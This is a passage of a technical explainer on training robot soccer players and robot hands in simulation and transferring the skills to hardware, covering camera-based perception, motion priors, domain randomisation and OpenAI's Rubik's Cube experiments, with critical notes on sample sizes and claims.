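The robot got the positions of the ball, the goals and the opponent from cameras around the pitch, so it could not have played anywhere without such cameras. The SoccerBot of Shao and colleagues still relied on motion capture in 2026, and *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes robust soccer with a robot's own cameras as an open challenge.

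Performance was also sensitive to the battery. The researchers list battery state and wear among the differences between robots that randomisation had to cover, but they did not vary motor strength. The extra mass affects walking in a similar way to weak motors, because the legs have more to carry, but it does not slow down a kick as a weak motor would.

Other parts of the method would have to be reworked for another robot, including the key poses for getting up and the knee penalty, which came from watching this robot break. A robot with stronger knees and weaker ankles would need a different penalty, and its designers might also discover this from damage to the robot.

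Haarnoja and colleagues describe the learned movements as safe, mainly meaning that they did not break the robot. By this standard, a policy that fell in 3 of 13 turns could still count as safe, because a 3.5 kg robot with bumpers can usually get up and keep playing. The knee penalty and the upright reward protect the hardware, the joint limits reduce collisions between the robot's own limbs, and the penalty for running at a nearby opponent discourages fouls. None of these terms limits the force the robot could apply to a person, and the tests did not measure that force.

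## What changes when a soccer robot must rely on its own cameras?

Motion-capture cameras around the pitch always gave the OP3 robot that Haarnoja and colleagues trained the exact position of the ball, even when the ball was behind the robot. A robot that relies on a camera in its head loses sight of the ball when it turns away, and blur or poor light can hide a ball that is in view. Each detection also arrives late, because the computer needs time to process the picture. The robot therefore has to remember where the ball was and estimate where it has rolled since.

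The robot must also control where it looks, because its neck joints determine what the camera records next. Researchers call this active vision.

### Training on pictures of a real room

In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained the OP3 for the same pitch with the same reward, but gave the policy images from a webcam on the robot's head instead of exact positions. The images were only 40 by 30 pixels so that the robot's computer could process them quickly enough.

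The simulated pictures had to resemble the real ones. The researchers used 250 to 300 photographs of the pitch and the room to build neural radiance fields, networks that learn a scene from photographs and can then draw it from new viewpoints. These networks cover only things that stay still, so MuJoCo drew the ball and the opponent, and the program added them to the picture. The researchers made four versions of the scene with different lighting and furniture, and the program picked one at random for each attempt. It also varied the brightness, contrast and colours.

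The new policy had a longer memory than the earlier one because its network kept a set of numbers that it updated at every step. During training, only the critic still received exact positions.

The agent learned to turn on the spot until it found the ball and then follow it with its head. The reward had no term for looking for the ball, but a robot that loses sight of the ball scores fewer goals, so the ordinary soccer reward was enough. To find out what the policy remembered, Tirumala and colleagues trained a simple add-on to predict positions from the policy's internal values, without changing the policy. In simulation, the add-on predicted the ball's position accurately even after the agent had kicked it out of view, but it was less accurate for the opponent's position.

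In simulation, the camera-based agent walked and kicked at about the same speed as one that received exact positions. It turned 12% more slowly in a test that started with the ball behind it, where it could not know how far to turn. The difference was larger on the real robot, in a test that gave it 12 seconds to get up and score past a motionless opponent.

| Agent | Scored in simulation | Scored on the robot |
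|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | 82% | 58% |
| Own camera | 86% | 40% |

The camera-based agent's drop from 86% to 40% is too large to be chance, even though the hardware test had only 20 attempts. It is less certain that the camera made the real robot worse than motion capture would have, because with samples this small, the difference between 40% and motion capture's 58% could be chance. The 58% cannot come from 20 attempts, since that would mean 11.6 goals. It matches the original OP3 project's result of 29 goals in 50 attempts with a ten-second limit.

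Tirumala and colleagues say that changing light and motion blur make the task harder for the camera-based agent. The method also ties the policy to one room, because a new pitch would need new photographs and probably more training.

### Simulating the detector's mistakes

In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (latest version August 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues simulate the robot's vision without rendering camera images. Their robot, the Booster T1, is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 30 kg. On the real robot, an object detector finds the ball in each camera image, and another program converts this into a position relative to the robot. The policy receives only that position, a signal for whether the detector found the ball, and the position and direction of the goal. The simulator therefore doesn't need to produce realistic images, but it must reproduce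 the detector's errors.

To measure those mistakes, the researchers recorded about an hour of the robot following a ball that a person moved around the field, while motion capture measured the true positions. From these recordings they built what they call a virtual perception system, which imitates four properties of the real one:

- The typical error in the ball's position is 0.149 + 0.124d metres, where d is the distance to the ball in metres. This is 27 cm for a ball one metre away and 77 cm for one five metres away.
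- Detections arrive after an average of 116 milliseconds, during which a ball rolling at one metre per second moves almost 12 cm.
- The detector produces about 25 positions a second, half as many as the policy's commands.
- It finds a ball within the camera's view 90% of the time at up to seven metres, and less often beyond that.

A simulated ball outside the camera's view produces no detection, so the policy has to learn to move the head.

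These errors are large for a robot that kicks with the arch of its 23 cm foot. To reduce them, the policy uses the last 50 observations, which cover one second. A network called an encoder compresses these observations into 64 numbers, and the policy chooses its action from those numbers and the current observation. During training, a second network, the decoder, reconstructs values available only in simulation, such as the ball's true position and velocity. Training uses the decoder's errors to adjust the encoder so that the 64 numbers keep more of the useful information. The student policy that learned to walk on rough ground similarly inferred hidden conditions from past readings.

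Over 4,096 kicking tests, the raw detections had a typical error of 0.344 metres in the last second before the kick, while the decoder's estimate had an error of 0.186 metres, 46% less. The researchers also trained a policy without the decoder and added one afterwards. The added decoder's estimates were no better than the raw detections, so that policy had not learned to filter out the noise. The OP3's policy learned to track the ball without a decoder, but it had a different kind of memory and received images as input.

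The goal stays still, so the robot can calculate the goal's direction from its own position on the field. It estimates its movement from its joints and motion sensor, and corrects the estimate when the camera detects goalposts or line markings. The error grew by about 4 cm every second without these corrections, but stayed within about one metre with them.

### Success across the field and with the ball hidden

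Wang and colleagues tested the T1 on a field 14 metres long and 9 metres wide, with no opponents. The robot started in the centre, and the ball started at one of several positions. If a kick missed but the ball stayed in play, the robot could kick again. A trial failed if the robot fell or the ball went out.

In 8,192 simulated tests, the robot scored about 90% of the time when the ball started near the goal. It scored less often from far away or from the side, where a small error in direction makes the shot miss. In the back half of the field, an error of more than 10° was enough to miss. Success also fell when the ball lay directly between the robot and the goal, because the robot had trouble choosing which foot to kick with. It fell again when the ball was so close that the robot had little time to locate it and adjust its steps.

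The real T1 scored in 80 to 90% of trials from positions in the front half and 60 to 70% from harder positions in the back half, and it never fell. These rates are close to the simulated ones, which suggests that imitating the detector's errors worked. However, each position had only ten trials, so a measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 98%. The rates are also not comparable with the OP3's 40%, because the T1 could kick more than once and did not have to get up first.

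Another simulated test measured how long the policy could work without detections. When the robot came within 1.4 metres of the ball, about a second before the kick, the researchers switched off detections for 0.1 to 1 second. With gaps of up to 0.3 seconds, the robot kicked the ball in more than 90% of trials and scored in more than half. With longer gaps, it failed to kick the ball in about 40% of trials, and its kicks were much less accurate.

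The real robot behaved similarly. It completed the kick after a gap of about 0.3 seconds in ball detections, but after a gap of about 0.6 seconds it lost track of the ball and began turning to search for it. The policy had one second of past observations, so it still had information about the ball. Wang and colleagues suggest that it took the longer gap as a sign that the ball had left the camera's view.

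### From task rewards to motion priors

The T1's policy learned from recordings of human movement, unlike either of the OP3 soccer policies. It used an adversarial motion prior, a method other researchers introduced for animated characters in 2021. The method adds a network called a discriminator, which learns to distinguish short stretches of recorded human movement from the robot's own. The policy receives a style reward when the discriminator classifies the robot's movement as recorded. As the policy improves, the discriminator keeps training on the robot's latest movements, so the policy must match the recordings more closely to get the same reward.

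Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillX*, give a common version of the formula. They train the discriminator to output a score D of 1 for human movement and −1 for the robot's, and calculate

style reward = max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

A movement that the discriminator scores as human (D = 1) gets the full reward of 1. One that it cannot classify (D = 0) gets 0.75, and one that it scores as the robot's (D = −1) gets 0. Training adds this reward to the task reward.

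The method doesn't require the robot to copy a particular recording at a particular time, so a small amount of data can be enough. Wang and colleagues used 76 seconds of walking and 30 seconds of inside-foot kicks. The T1 also learned a kick that was not in the recordings. When the goal was behind it, the robot pivoted on one foot and hooked the ball round with the other, so it didn't have to turn its whole body.

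People still designed much of the behaviour. The T1's reward had 17 terms, including one that rewarded moving the foot sideways when it touched the ball and one that penalised moving it forwards. The inside-foot kick therefore came partly from these terms, not only from the recordings.

Without the motion prior, the T1's policy still walked, turned and kicked, but it moved aggressively and switched rapidly from foot to foot during kicks. Wang and colleagues note that such behaviour can earn a high reward in simulation while being physically implausible. A motion prior discourages it without engineers having to write a penalty for each unwanted movement. Haarnoja and colleagues had written a penalty by hand after the OP3 broke its knees. Discouraging such behaviour matters more for a heavy robot, which is harder to balance and can do more damage when it falls.

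Kong and colleagues, who improved the Unitree G1's shooting by measuring a ball, also compared ways of using human movement in training. They recorded 13 human kicks and first trained a policy to copy them, with the ball where the kicker had it. In a second stage, they moved the ball around and added rewards for approaching it and striking it towards the goal. They tested this method and others on 5,000 simulated shots each, at a goal two metres wide and five metres away.

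| Training | Shots scored | Human-likeness (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | 24.9% | 2.0 |
| Adversarial motion prior | 54.4% | 4.0 |
| Copying and task rewards in a single stage | 72.0% | 6.0 |
| Copying first, then task rewards | 99.7% | 8.0 |
| Copying first, but no ball rewards later | 4.0% | 8.5 |

The policy in the last row moved most like a person but rarely scored, so natural movement cannot replace a task reward. The human-likeness scores are weak evidence because they come from one language model, GPT-6 Astra, judging pictures of 20 attempts by each policy.

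Ye and colleagues found that human recordings help with some skills more than others. They trained one policy for the Noetix E1, a humanoid with 25 motorised joints, to stop, dribble and shoot a ball. With task rewards alone, the robot stopped the ball in 97% of simulated trials, but scored in only 9% and dribbled successfully in 5%. Adding a motion prior based on the recordings raised scoring to 87% and dribbling to 94%. Their full method, which uses a separate prior and critic for each skill, raised scoring to 95% and dribbling to 100%.

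These comparisons all come from simulation, and each research group tested its method against versions it had built itself. The versions without human recordings kept rewards that the researchers had designed for use with the recordings. The results therefore show that those rewards did not work well alone, but more carefully designed ones might have done better. The small OP3 robot learned to play without human recordings, although its designers guided it heavily in other ways.

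### Different sensors, different kinds of memory

The three other humanoid systems from 2026 differ mainly in how much of the ball-finding the policy does. In Kong and colleagues' system, it does little. The G1 has a depth camera, which measures distances as well as recording a picture, and a laser scanner (lidar) that helps track the robot's own position. When the ball leaves the camera's view, a program keeps the ball's last known position on the field and recalculates its direction from the robot as the robot moves. This works well for a ball at rest, but a rolling ball will have moved from that position.

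Ye and colleagues train their policy to estimate the ball's velocity from its last five observations. In a simulated task where the robot had to stop the ball, dribble it past three points and shoot, the full method succeeded 81.7% of the time. Removing the velocity estimate lowered the success rate to 44.4%, while using one shared motion prior instead of separate ones lowered it only to 79.3%, so the velocity estimate mattered far more on this task.

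On the real E1, Ye and colleagues' policy succeeded in 29 of 40 trials across four dribbling and shooting tasks. A policy with a single shared motion prior and none of the other additions succeeded in only two. Both policies relied on motion capture, and a person gave the command to switch from dribbling to shooting. Ye and colleagues also ran their policy with a camera on the robot's head, but only to show that this was possible, and they report no success rate.

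*DAVIS* (Jin, Huo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the most to the policy. Its E1 robot has no separate ball detector and no system for tracking its position on the field. The robot uses separate policies for shooting and dribbling, each trained with an adversarial motion prior. Both receive a single depth image and recent readings from the joints and motion sensor. The dribbling policy also receives a direction from a person with a joystick.

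Early in training, such a policy cannot find the ball in the picture, so it has little chance to learn what to do with it. Jin and colleagues solved this by starting with the true position and gradually replacing it with the policy's own estimate:

position used = (1 − β) × true position + β × estimated position

At first β is 0, so the policy can learn to approach and kick the ball while another part of the network learns to locate it. By the end β is 1, and the policy depends entirely on its own estimates. In simulated penalties, the full method scored 84% of the time. When the policy had to use its own estimates from the start of training, it scored 32% of the time, and when it received no position estimates, it never scored.

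Head movement was just as important. With the head fixed and the rewards adjusted to make the body face the ball instead, the robot scored no penalties and failed every attempt to dribble around a row of poles. A simple rule that kept the camera pointed at the estimated ball position worked about as well as learned head movement for penalties, where the ball lies still. The rule succeeded 88% of the time and learned head movement 84%. In the dribbling test, where the ball and the robot both move, learned head movement succeeded 70% of the time and the rule never did.

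The real E1 scored 87 of 147 penalties (59%), compared with 85% in the main simulated test. The gap would probably be larger if the starting angles matched, because the simulated robot started at angles of up to 100° and the real one at no more than 45°. Jin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to missing depth readings and other sensor errors that their simulation did not reproduce well. The policy also has no memory of earlier images. If the ball disappeared and the policy had not learned to recover it, the robot switched to an ordinary walking controller.

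| Researchers | Sensing in the hardware test | Human movement data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirumala and colleagues | Webcam pictures | None | 8 of 20 attempts to get up and score |
| Wang and colleagues | Camera and ball detector | 106 seconds | 60 to 90% in most positions, with repeat kicks allowed |
| Kong and colleagues | Depth camera, ball detector and lidar | 13 kicks | 75 of 90 shots |
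| Ye and colleagues | Motion capture | Recordings for each skill | 29 of 40 dribbling and shooting tasks |
| Jin and colleagues | Depth pictures | Recordings for a motion prior | 87 of 147 penalties and 58 of 84 dribbling tasks |

The tasks, robots and definitions of success differ too much to rank the results. The two policies that worked directly from camera images lost a lot of accuracy on hardware, while the T1's policy, whose training reproduced measured detector errors, lost little. This favours giving the policy a simple description of the ball's position, but no experiment has compared the two approaches on the same robot and task.

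### What winning at RoboCup shows

A team from Tsinghua University also used Wang and colleagues' policy to win the adult-size humanoid league at RoboCup 2025 and the soccer tournament at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11. The robots had to play without human control or outside cameras, and the rules banned lidar and other sensors that go beyond human senses. The team had little time to adapt its robots to the venue, so the matches are good evidence that the policy can work outside a laboratory.

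The results are much weaker evidence of how much learning contributed to the wins. A behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules for choosing actions, controlled the team. It handled kick-offs and free kicks, gave each robot a role, and used an ordinary walking controller to move the robots into position. Only the main attacker could use the learned policy, and only when the ball was close. Wang and colleagues say the policy contributed to several goals, but do not give a number. The results also depended on the opponents, the robots and the rest of the team's software. To isolate the policy's effect, the team would have to play similar matches using a scripted kick instead of the learned one.

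Wang and colleagues compared their policy with a rule-based strategy from the RoboCup runner-up, starting the robot 1.5 metres from the ball at different angles. The learned policy took about 1.5 seconds to kick from every direction. The rule-based strategy took about two seconds when the robot already faced the goal and about five when the goal was behind it, because the robot had to walk around the ball and line itself up. They ran only five tests per direction, and the two systems also walked differently, so the result does not show how much of the advantage came from learning to kick.

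The learned policy receives no information about teammates or opponents, so during matches the behaviour tree activated it only when the space in front of the robot was clear enough to avoid an illegal collision.

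## How did a robot hand learn to turn a block and a Rubik's Cube?

A robot hand turning an object has to control it with several fingers throughout, whereas a soccer robot touches the ball only briefly. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI published two experiments in which a human-like robot hand turned a block and then the faces of a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI trained both policies only in simulation. The researchers chose the ranges for domain randomisation themselves for the block and automated that choice for the Rubik's Cube.

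### Why hands are hard to control

Both experiments used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints moved by 20 pairs of tendons. It had been on sale since 2005, but *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) notes that few people used it because it was so hard to control.

The task is difficult because of the changing grip as well as the number of joints. To turn a block a long way, some fingers have to let go and take a new hold while others keep the block from falling. Each change of grip changes the forces on the block. Traditional controllers calculate finger movements from a model of the hand and the object. *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022), a later project on the same task, reports that these controllers work well while the fingers do not slip but struggle when contacts keep forming and breaking.

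The fingers also hide much of the object from cameras. Touch sensors could help, but the ones in this hand measure fluid pressure inside each fingertip, which also changes with temperature and air pressure. Andrychowicz and colleagues judged them too hard to simulate and left them out. Their policy received only the positions of the five fingertips, from motion capture, and the object's position and orientation.

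### Turning a block

The researchers placed a block on the palm and gave the policy a target orientation. When the block came within about 23° of the target, the program set a new one. A trial's score was the number of targets reached in a row. The trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets.

If dₜ is the angle between the block and its target at step t, the reward for that step was

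rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

The policy earned points for turning the block towards the target and lost them for turning it away, so it gained nothing by rocking the block back and forth. It also received 5 points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block.

The MuJoCo simulation was only a rough copy of the hand. It moved the joints directly instead of through tendons and treated the fingertips as rigid. The researchers therefore varied the block's size by up to 5%, friction by up to 30%, and the masses of the block and the hand by up to 50%. They also added effects missing from the simulator, including motor delays, play in the gears, and small random pushes on the block. To measure how much this helped, they trained policies with parts of the randomisation removed and ran each one ten times on the real hand.

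| Training | Median targets in a row | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 13 | 50 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 45 |
| Fixed physical properties | 2 | 7 |
| No added effects such as delays | 2 | 16 |
| No randomisation | 0 | 6 |

The fully randomised policy's scores ranged from 1 to 50, so its median is only a rough estimate. However, the policy without randomisation never got past six targets, and Andrychowicz and colleagues alternated between the policies in case the hand's condition changed. This is strong evidence that randomisation was necessary. Learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience with full randomisation, compared with about three years in a single fixed world. The fully randomised policy still did worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50.

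Adding sensor noise during training made little clear difference when motion capture, which is very accurate, located the block. When a neural network located the block from three camera images instead, training without noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

The policy also needed memory. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could predict from its memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Policies without memory reached a median of 3.5 targets on the real hand and often got stuck, although the researchers tested them at a different time from the policy with memory.

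Other objects were harder than the block. The hand reached a median of five targets with an eight-sided prism and managed only a few turns with a ball. It most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, and a policy trained with that joint locked raised the block's median to 28.5 targets. Sometimes an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have.

The policy learned several grips that people use, such as pinching the block between two fingertips, holding it with three, and gripping it with the whole hand. It also learned to move its fingers to new positions in turn and to let gravity rotate the block. The researchers supplied no human demonstrations, and the reward had no term for grips. For precise grips, the policy tended to use the little finger rather than the index finger, probably because this hand's little finger has an extra joint. This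 suggests that the grips came from the task and the shape of the hand, which is modeled on a human hand. The evidence is pictures and video, with no count of how often each grip occurred.

### Automatic domain randomisation

Manually chosen randomization ranges can stop working when the robot changes. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, reran the original block policy after modifying the hand and its surroundings. The median number of targets it reached fell from 13 to 2.

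They replaced the fixed ranges with automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which widens each range as the policy improves:

1. Start with one simulated world that matches measurements of the real hand. Each property has a lower and an upper limit, and at first both equal the measured value.
2. Pick a property and one of its two limits at random. Set the property to that limit, and draw all other properties from their current ranges.
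3. Run the policy in this world and record how many targets it reaches.
4. When a limit has enough results, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by one step. If it is below a low threshold, move it back by one step. Otherwise leave it where it is. Then clear the results.
5. Throughout, keep training the policy in worlds drawn from the current ranges.

Testing at a limit shows whether the policy can handle the most extreme value it currently trains on. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the real cube is 57 mm wide, the step is 1 mm, and the thresholds are 20 and 5 targets. The upper limit for the cube's size might then change like this:

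| Update | Size tested | Average targets reached | New upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 mm | 24 | 58 mm |
| 2 | 58 mm | 21 | 59 mm |
| 3 | 59 mm | 4 | 58 mm |

The policy could not yet handle a 59 mm cube, so the program went back to 58 mm. It will try 59 mm again once the policy averages more than 20 targets at 58 mm. The program adjusts the lower size limit separately. In the real experiment, the size range for the Rubik's Cube grew to 49–66 mm, and simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

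ADR can widen only the ranges of properties that the simulator has. To imitate effects that the simulator lacks, Akkaya and colleagues mixed the policy's commands with those of a second network, whose random connections changed for each attempt. In tests between simulators, this worked better than using a network trained to disturb the policy. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of random disturbances.

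Gradually increasing the difficulty also saved training time. Policies that started with wide, fixed ranges learned more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the longer they took.

Akkaya and colleagues compared ADR with manually chosen ranges on the block task, training both policies for about 14 days with the same amount of computing. In simulation, the ADR policy reached an average of 40.5 targets and the policy with manually chosen ranges reached 42.5. On the real hand, the averages were 13.3 and 2.7, a gap that the simulated scores did not predict.

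With months of training, ADR averaged 32 targets on the real hand, with a median of 42. To measure how much randomisation a policy had learned to handle, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the widths of its d ranges:

ADR entropy = (1/d) Σ ln(upper limitᵢ − lower limitᵢ)

This was 0.393 for the policy trained for months, and at most −0.348 for the one trained with hand-chosen ranges. The difference of 0.741 means the first policy's ranges were typically about twice as wide (e^0.741 ≈ 2.1).

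### The Rubik's Cube trials

A Rubik's Cube is harder to handle than a block because it has moving parts. If one face is misaligned, the faces next to it lock, so the hand has to turn each face precisely without twisting the others or dropping the cube. Akkaya and colleagues built a simulated cube from 26 rigid pieces and matched it only roughly to a real one, relying on automatic domain randomization (ADR) to cover the differences.

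The policy learned to turn the top face by 90° and to flip the cube to bring another face to the top. Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional program, computed the sequence of turns.

The policy also needed the angle of each face as input. For most tests, the researchers used a modified Giiker cube, a commercial cube with built-in sensors that sends its face angles over Bluetooth. Cameras located the cube as a whole, and motion capture still located the fingertips. A second system used camera images to estimate the face angles as well. It used an ordinary cube with a corner cut out of each centre sticker so that the network could detect which way the face was turned.

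Training ran for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 computers with 32 processor cores each, and covered about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The researchers changed the simulator, the network and ADR during training.

They tested each policy ten times on the same scramble, which they drew at random using the World Cube Association's software. Each trial began with a solved cube, and the hand carried out the scramble. This takes the same kinds of movement as solving the cube and is easier to set up correctly. The full sequence had 43 steps (26 quarter turns and 17 flips). The halfway mark was 22 steps, including 15 quarter turns.

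| Training | Source of face angles | Average steps | Reached halfway | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy as above | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

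OpenAI's well-known figures of 60% and 20% come from these results. Because there were only ten trials, the figures are compatible with true rates of about 31% to 83% and 6% to 51%, respectively.

The table is weaker evidence for ADR than the block results. After equal training, the ADR policy completed only two more steps than the policy trained with hand-chosen ranges. The large improvement came with months of further training on more computers, and no policy with hand-chosen ranges was trained for as long.

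### Adapting during a trial

Akkaya and colleagues argue that ADR works because it forces the policy to adapt. No single way of moving suits every simulated world, so the policy does better if it uses the first few seconds of a trial to infer how the hand and cube behave. Its network connections stay fixed during a trial, and only its memory changes. The ANYmal robot's student policy adapted to rough ground in a similar way, but it was trained to copy a teacher policy.

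To test this, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand repeatedly flipped the cube. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones about 4. They then disturbed the policy after the 10th and 30th flips in three ways:

- When they erased its memory, the next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again.
- When they suddenly changed the simulated physics, flips also slowed down for a while. The policy dropped the cube more often than after losing its memory, presumably because it was still moving in a way that suited the old physics.
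- When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined, but performance never fully recovered.

The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hardest worlds would have dropped out of the average early, and the policy would have seemed to improve even if it had learned nothing. The first flip is slow partly because the cube starts in a random position. The cube was already well placed in the hand when the memory was erased, so the slowdown that followed is better evidence of adaptation.

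The researchers also trained a separate network to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of a trial. Within a few seconds, it correctly predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, but its accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50 to 60%. For policies trained on the block, accuracy for size rose from 68% with the narrowest training ranges to 83% with much wider ones. This supports the idea that varied training encourages adaptation.

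The evidence from the physical hand is less systematic. The policy could still turn and flip the cube when the hand wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were tied together, and when someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but the researchers did not measure success rates in these tests. They noticed that the hand was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, which is consistent with the policy not having adapted yet.

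### Did the hand solve the Rubik's Cube?

OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), opens by claiming that the company had trained two neural networks to solve the puzzle. Critics objected that Kociemba's algorithm had worked out the solution and that the networks only carried out the moves. The announcement does name the algorithm, and a footnote explains that OpenAI concentrated on perception and handling because those were still difficult for machines. Akkaya and colleagues also state that they were not studying how to find the solution.

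Using existing software to solve the puzzle was reasonable for research on robot hands, and the handling is no less impressive for it. But the headline was misleading, because to most people, solving a Rubik's Cube means working out which faces to turn.

The objection to the success rate is more serious. OpenAI first says that the robot solves the cube 60% of the time, and explains only much later that this applies to scrambles that take 15 turns to undo. The figure comes from trials that reached the halfway mark of a normal scramble. The announcement says the 20% figure applies to a "maximally difficult" scramble. No position needs more than 26 quarter turns, but almost all need fewer, and the researchers had picked their scramble at random rather than for its difficulty. Its position might therefore have had a shorter solution than the 26 turns the hand carried out.

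Both success rates also depended on using the cube with built-in sensors. The announcement shows this cube among its prototypes but does not mention it when giving the rates. The hand never completed the scramble with cameras alone.

OpenAI concluded that a policy can handle a real object without an accurate model of it if training is varied enough, and the block experiments support this well. The project still relied on domain knowledge, although OpenAI claimed in its announcement that ADR removes the need for it. The researchers chose which properties to vary, strengthened the hand, and added some of its tendons to the simulation. Akkaya and colleagues report that the better model of the hand improved performance significantly.

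### Similar results with far less computing

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists DeXtreme as the next step after OpenAI's two experiments. In DeXtreme, Handa and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, repeated the block task but not the Rubik's Cube. They used the Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and 16 motorised joints and costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand. They tracked the block with three ordinary cameras and no motion capture.

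Their best policy trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs. OpenAI's 2019 block experiments had trained for two weeks or more on 32 GPUs and 400 servers. Much of the saving came from Isaac Gym, the GPU simulator, which ran 16,384 simulated hands on each GPU. ADR used 40% of these hands to test the limits of its ranges. It averaged results over 256 attempts and used the same thresholds as the example above, 20 and 5 targets. The range for the block's friction multiplier widened from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.6.

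Handa and colleagues tested the policy in ten trials on each of three days. It averaged 25 targets in a row, with a best of 112. With scores capped at 50, as in OpenAI's tests, the average is about 21. A policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 12, but it trained for only 34 hours.

OpenAI's 2018 policy averaged 15.2 with cameras, and its best ADR policy averaged 32 with motion capture. Handa and colleagues used a different hand and set harder targets, since OpenAI's targets always had one face of the block pointing straight up. The comparison shows that similar results no longer required OpenAI's budget, but these differences prevent a precise ranking of the methods.

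The hardware was still fragile. Cables in the fingers sometimes burned, and the hand had to sit idle for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials. A loose wire affected the thumb during most of the experiments, but the policy worked surprisingly well despite it.

Handa and colleagues also found that policies that differed only in the random numbers used in training could perform about equally in simulation but very differently on the real hand. They found another weakness in ADR, which tests one limit at a time and draws the other properties at random. A policy may pass with a very slippery block and with a very long delay but fail when both occur together, which rarely happens in the tests. Running ADR separately on each of the eight GPUs gave the policy more varied combinations but only partly solved the problem.

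## How well do simulation-trained hands handle objects now?

OpenAI's best-known policies each handled a single object, a block or a Rubik's Cube. Most projects from 2025 and 2026 train on many shapes, then test the real hand on objects that were not in the simulation. These hands now handle rigid objects of moderate size fairly well. They are less reliable with thin or heavy tools, and there is little evidence yet that they can do precise assembly.

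### Turning objects in the hand

In *DexNDM*, Liu, Wang and Yi (2025) trained the small LEAP Hand to spin objects about a chosen axis with the wrist at various angles. They rewarded rotation about that axis and penalized effort and other movement of the object. This was not enough for long objects, so they added a reward for reaching an intermediate pose. They trained separate policies for different categories of object, then trained one policy to copy the successful attempts of all of them. The final policy receives the wrist's orientation, the chosen axis, and the recent joint angles and commands, with no camera or touch data.

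To correct a simulator, the ASAP project had recorded a humanoid attempting its task. This is harder with a hand, because a policy that cannot yet turn a long object drops it, and somebody has to put it back. Liu, Wang and Yi avoided the problem by training a small network for each joint:

next angle of joint i = fᵢ(recent angles and commands of joint i)

The object and the other fingers affect this joint, but the network receives information about them only through the joint's own response, such as a lag behind its command. The recordings therefore don't need to include the objects the hand will later handle. The researchers applied random loads to the hand and let it collect data without supervision. They used the resulting model to train a second policy, which adjusts the first one's commands and, unlike ASAP's correction, stays in use on the real hand.

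Their mathematical argument uses the KL divergence, the same measure of difference that the OP3 project used. Let P describe whole-hand movements during the task, Q those under random loads, and g the step that discards everything except one joint. Then

KL(g(P) ‖ g(Q)) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q)

Discarding information cannot make the two sets of movements more different, so a one-joint model should meet fewer unfamiliar situations. But the discarded information might have improved the model's predictions, so the researchers rely on experiments to argue that one joint's history is enough.

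On the real hand, the policy rotated animal figures and objects up to 5.33 times as long as they were wide. With the palm facing down, it rotated objects 10 to 16 cm long about one full turn around their long axis, which the researchers believe nobody had done before.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*, set a stricter task, in which the fingers must bring an object to a chosen position as well as a chosen orientation. They used the Sharpa Wave, a hand with 22 joints, and a camera to locate the object. The reward paid for approaching the target and for staying there for one second. A smaller term paid for keeping the grip as secure as it was at the start:

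grip reward = 1 − (fraction of grip quality lost)²

If the grip loses half its quality, this reward falls from 1 to 0.75. Quality depends mainly on the direction of push or twist the fingers can resist least, so squeezing harder in one direction does not help much.

Training began with turns of up to 5° and shifts of up to 10 mm, and widened to 180° and 30 mm as the policy improved. In simulation, this policy reached 59.5% of its first targets, compared with 6.2% for one trained on the full range from the start. To help the policy transfer to hardware, the researchers randomised friction, mass and motor settings, added errors to the object's estimated position, and delayed the estimate by up to 150 milliseconds.

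Two policies then ran on the real hand, with ten trials each and three targets per trial. The policy trained with the grip reward reached all three targets in eight trials, and the one trained without it did so in two. In simulation, the same reward had raised the success rate only from 53.7% to 59.1%. A possible reason for the smaller gain is that simulated fingers can hold an object in a loose grip that fails on the real hand. On the real hand, the policy trained without the reward gradually lost contact with the object and often dropped it.

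### Picking things up

*COWBOY* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hardware test among these projects. The robot has a wheeled base, an arm, a LEAP Hand and a camera on a movable neck. In simulation, a policy that had to learn everything at once by reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time without obstacles but never in cluttered scenes.

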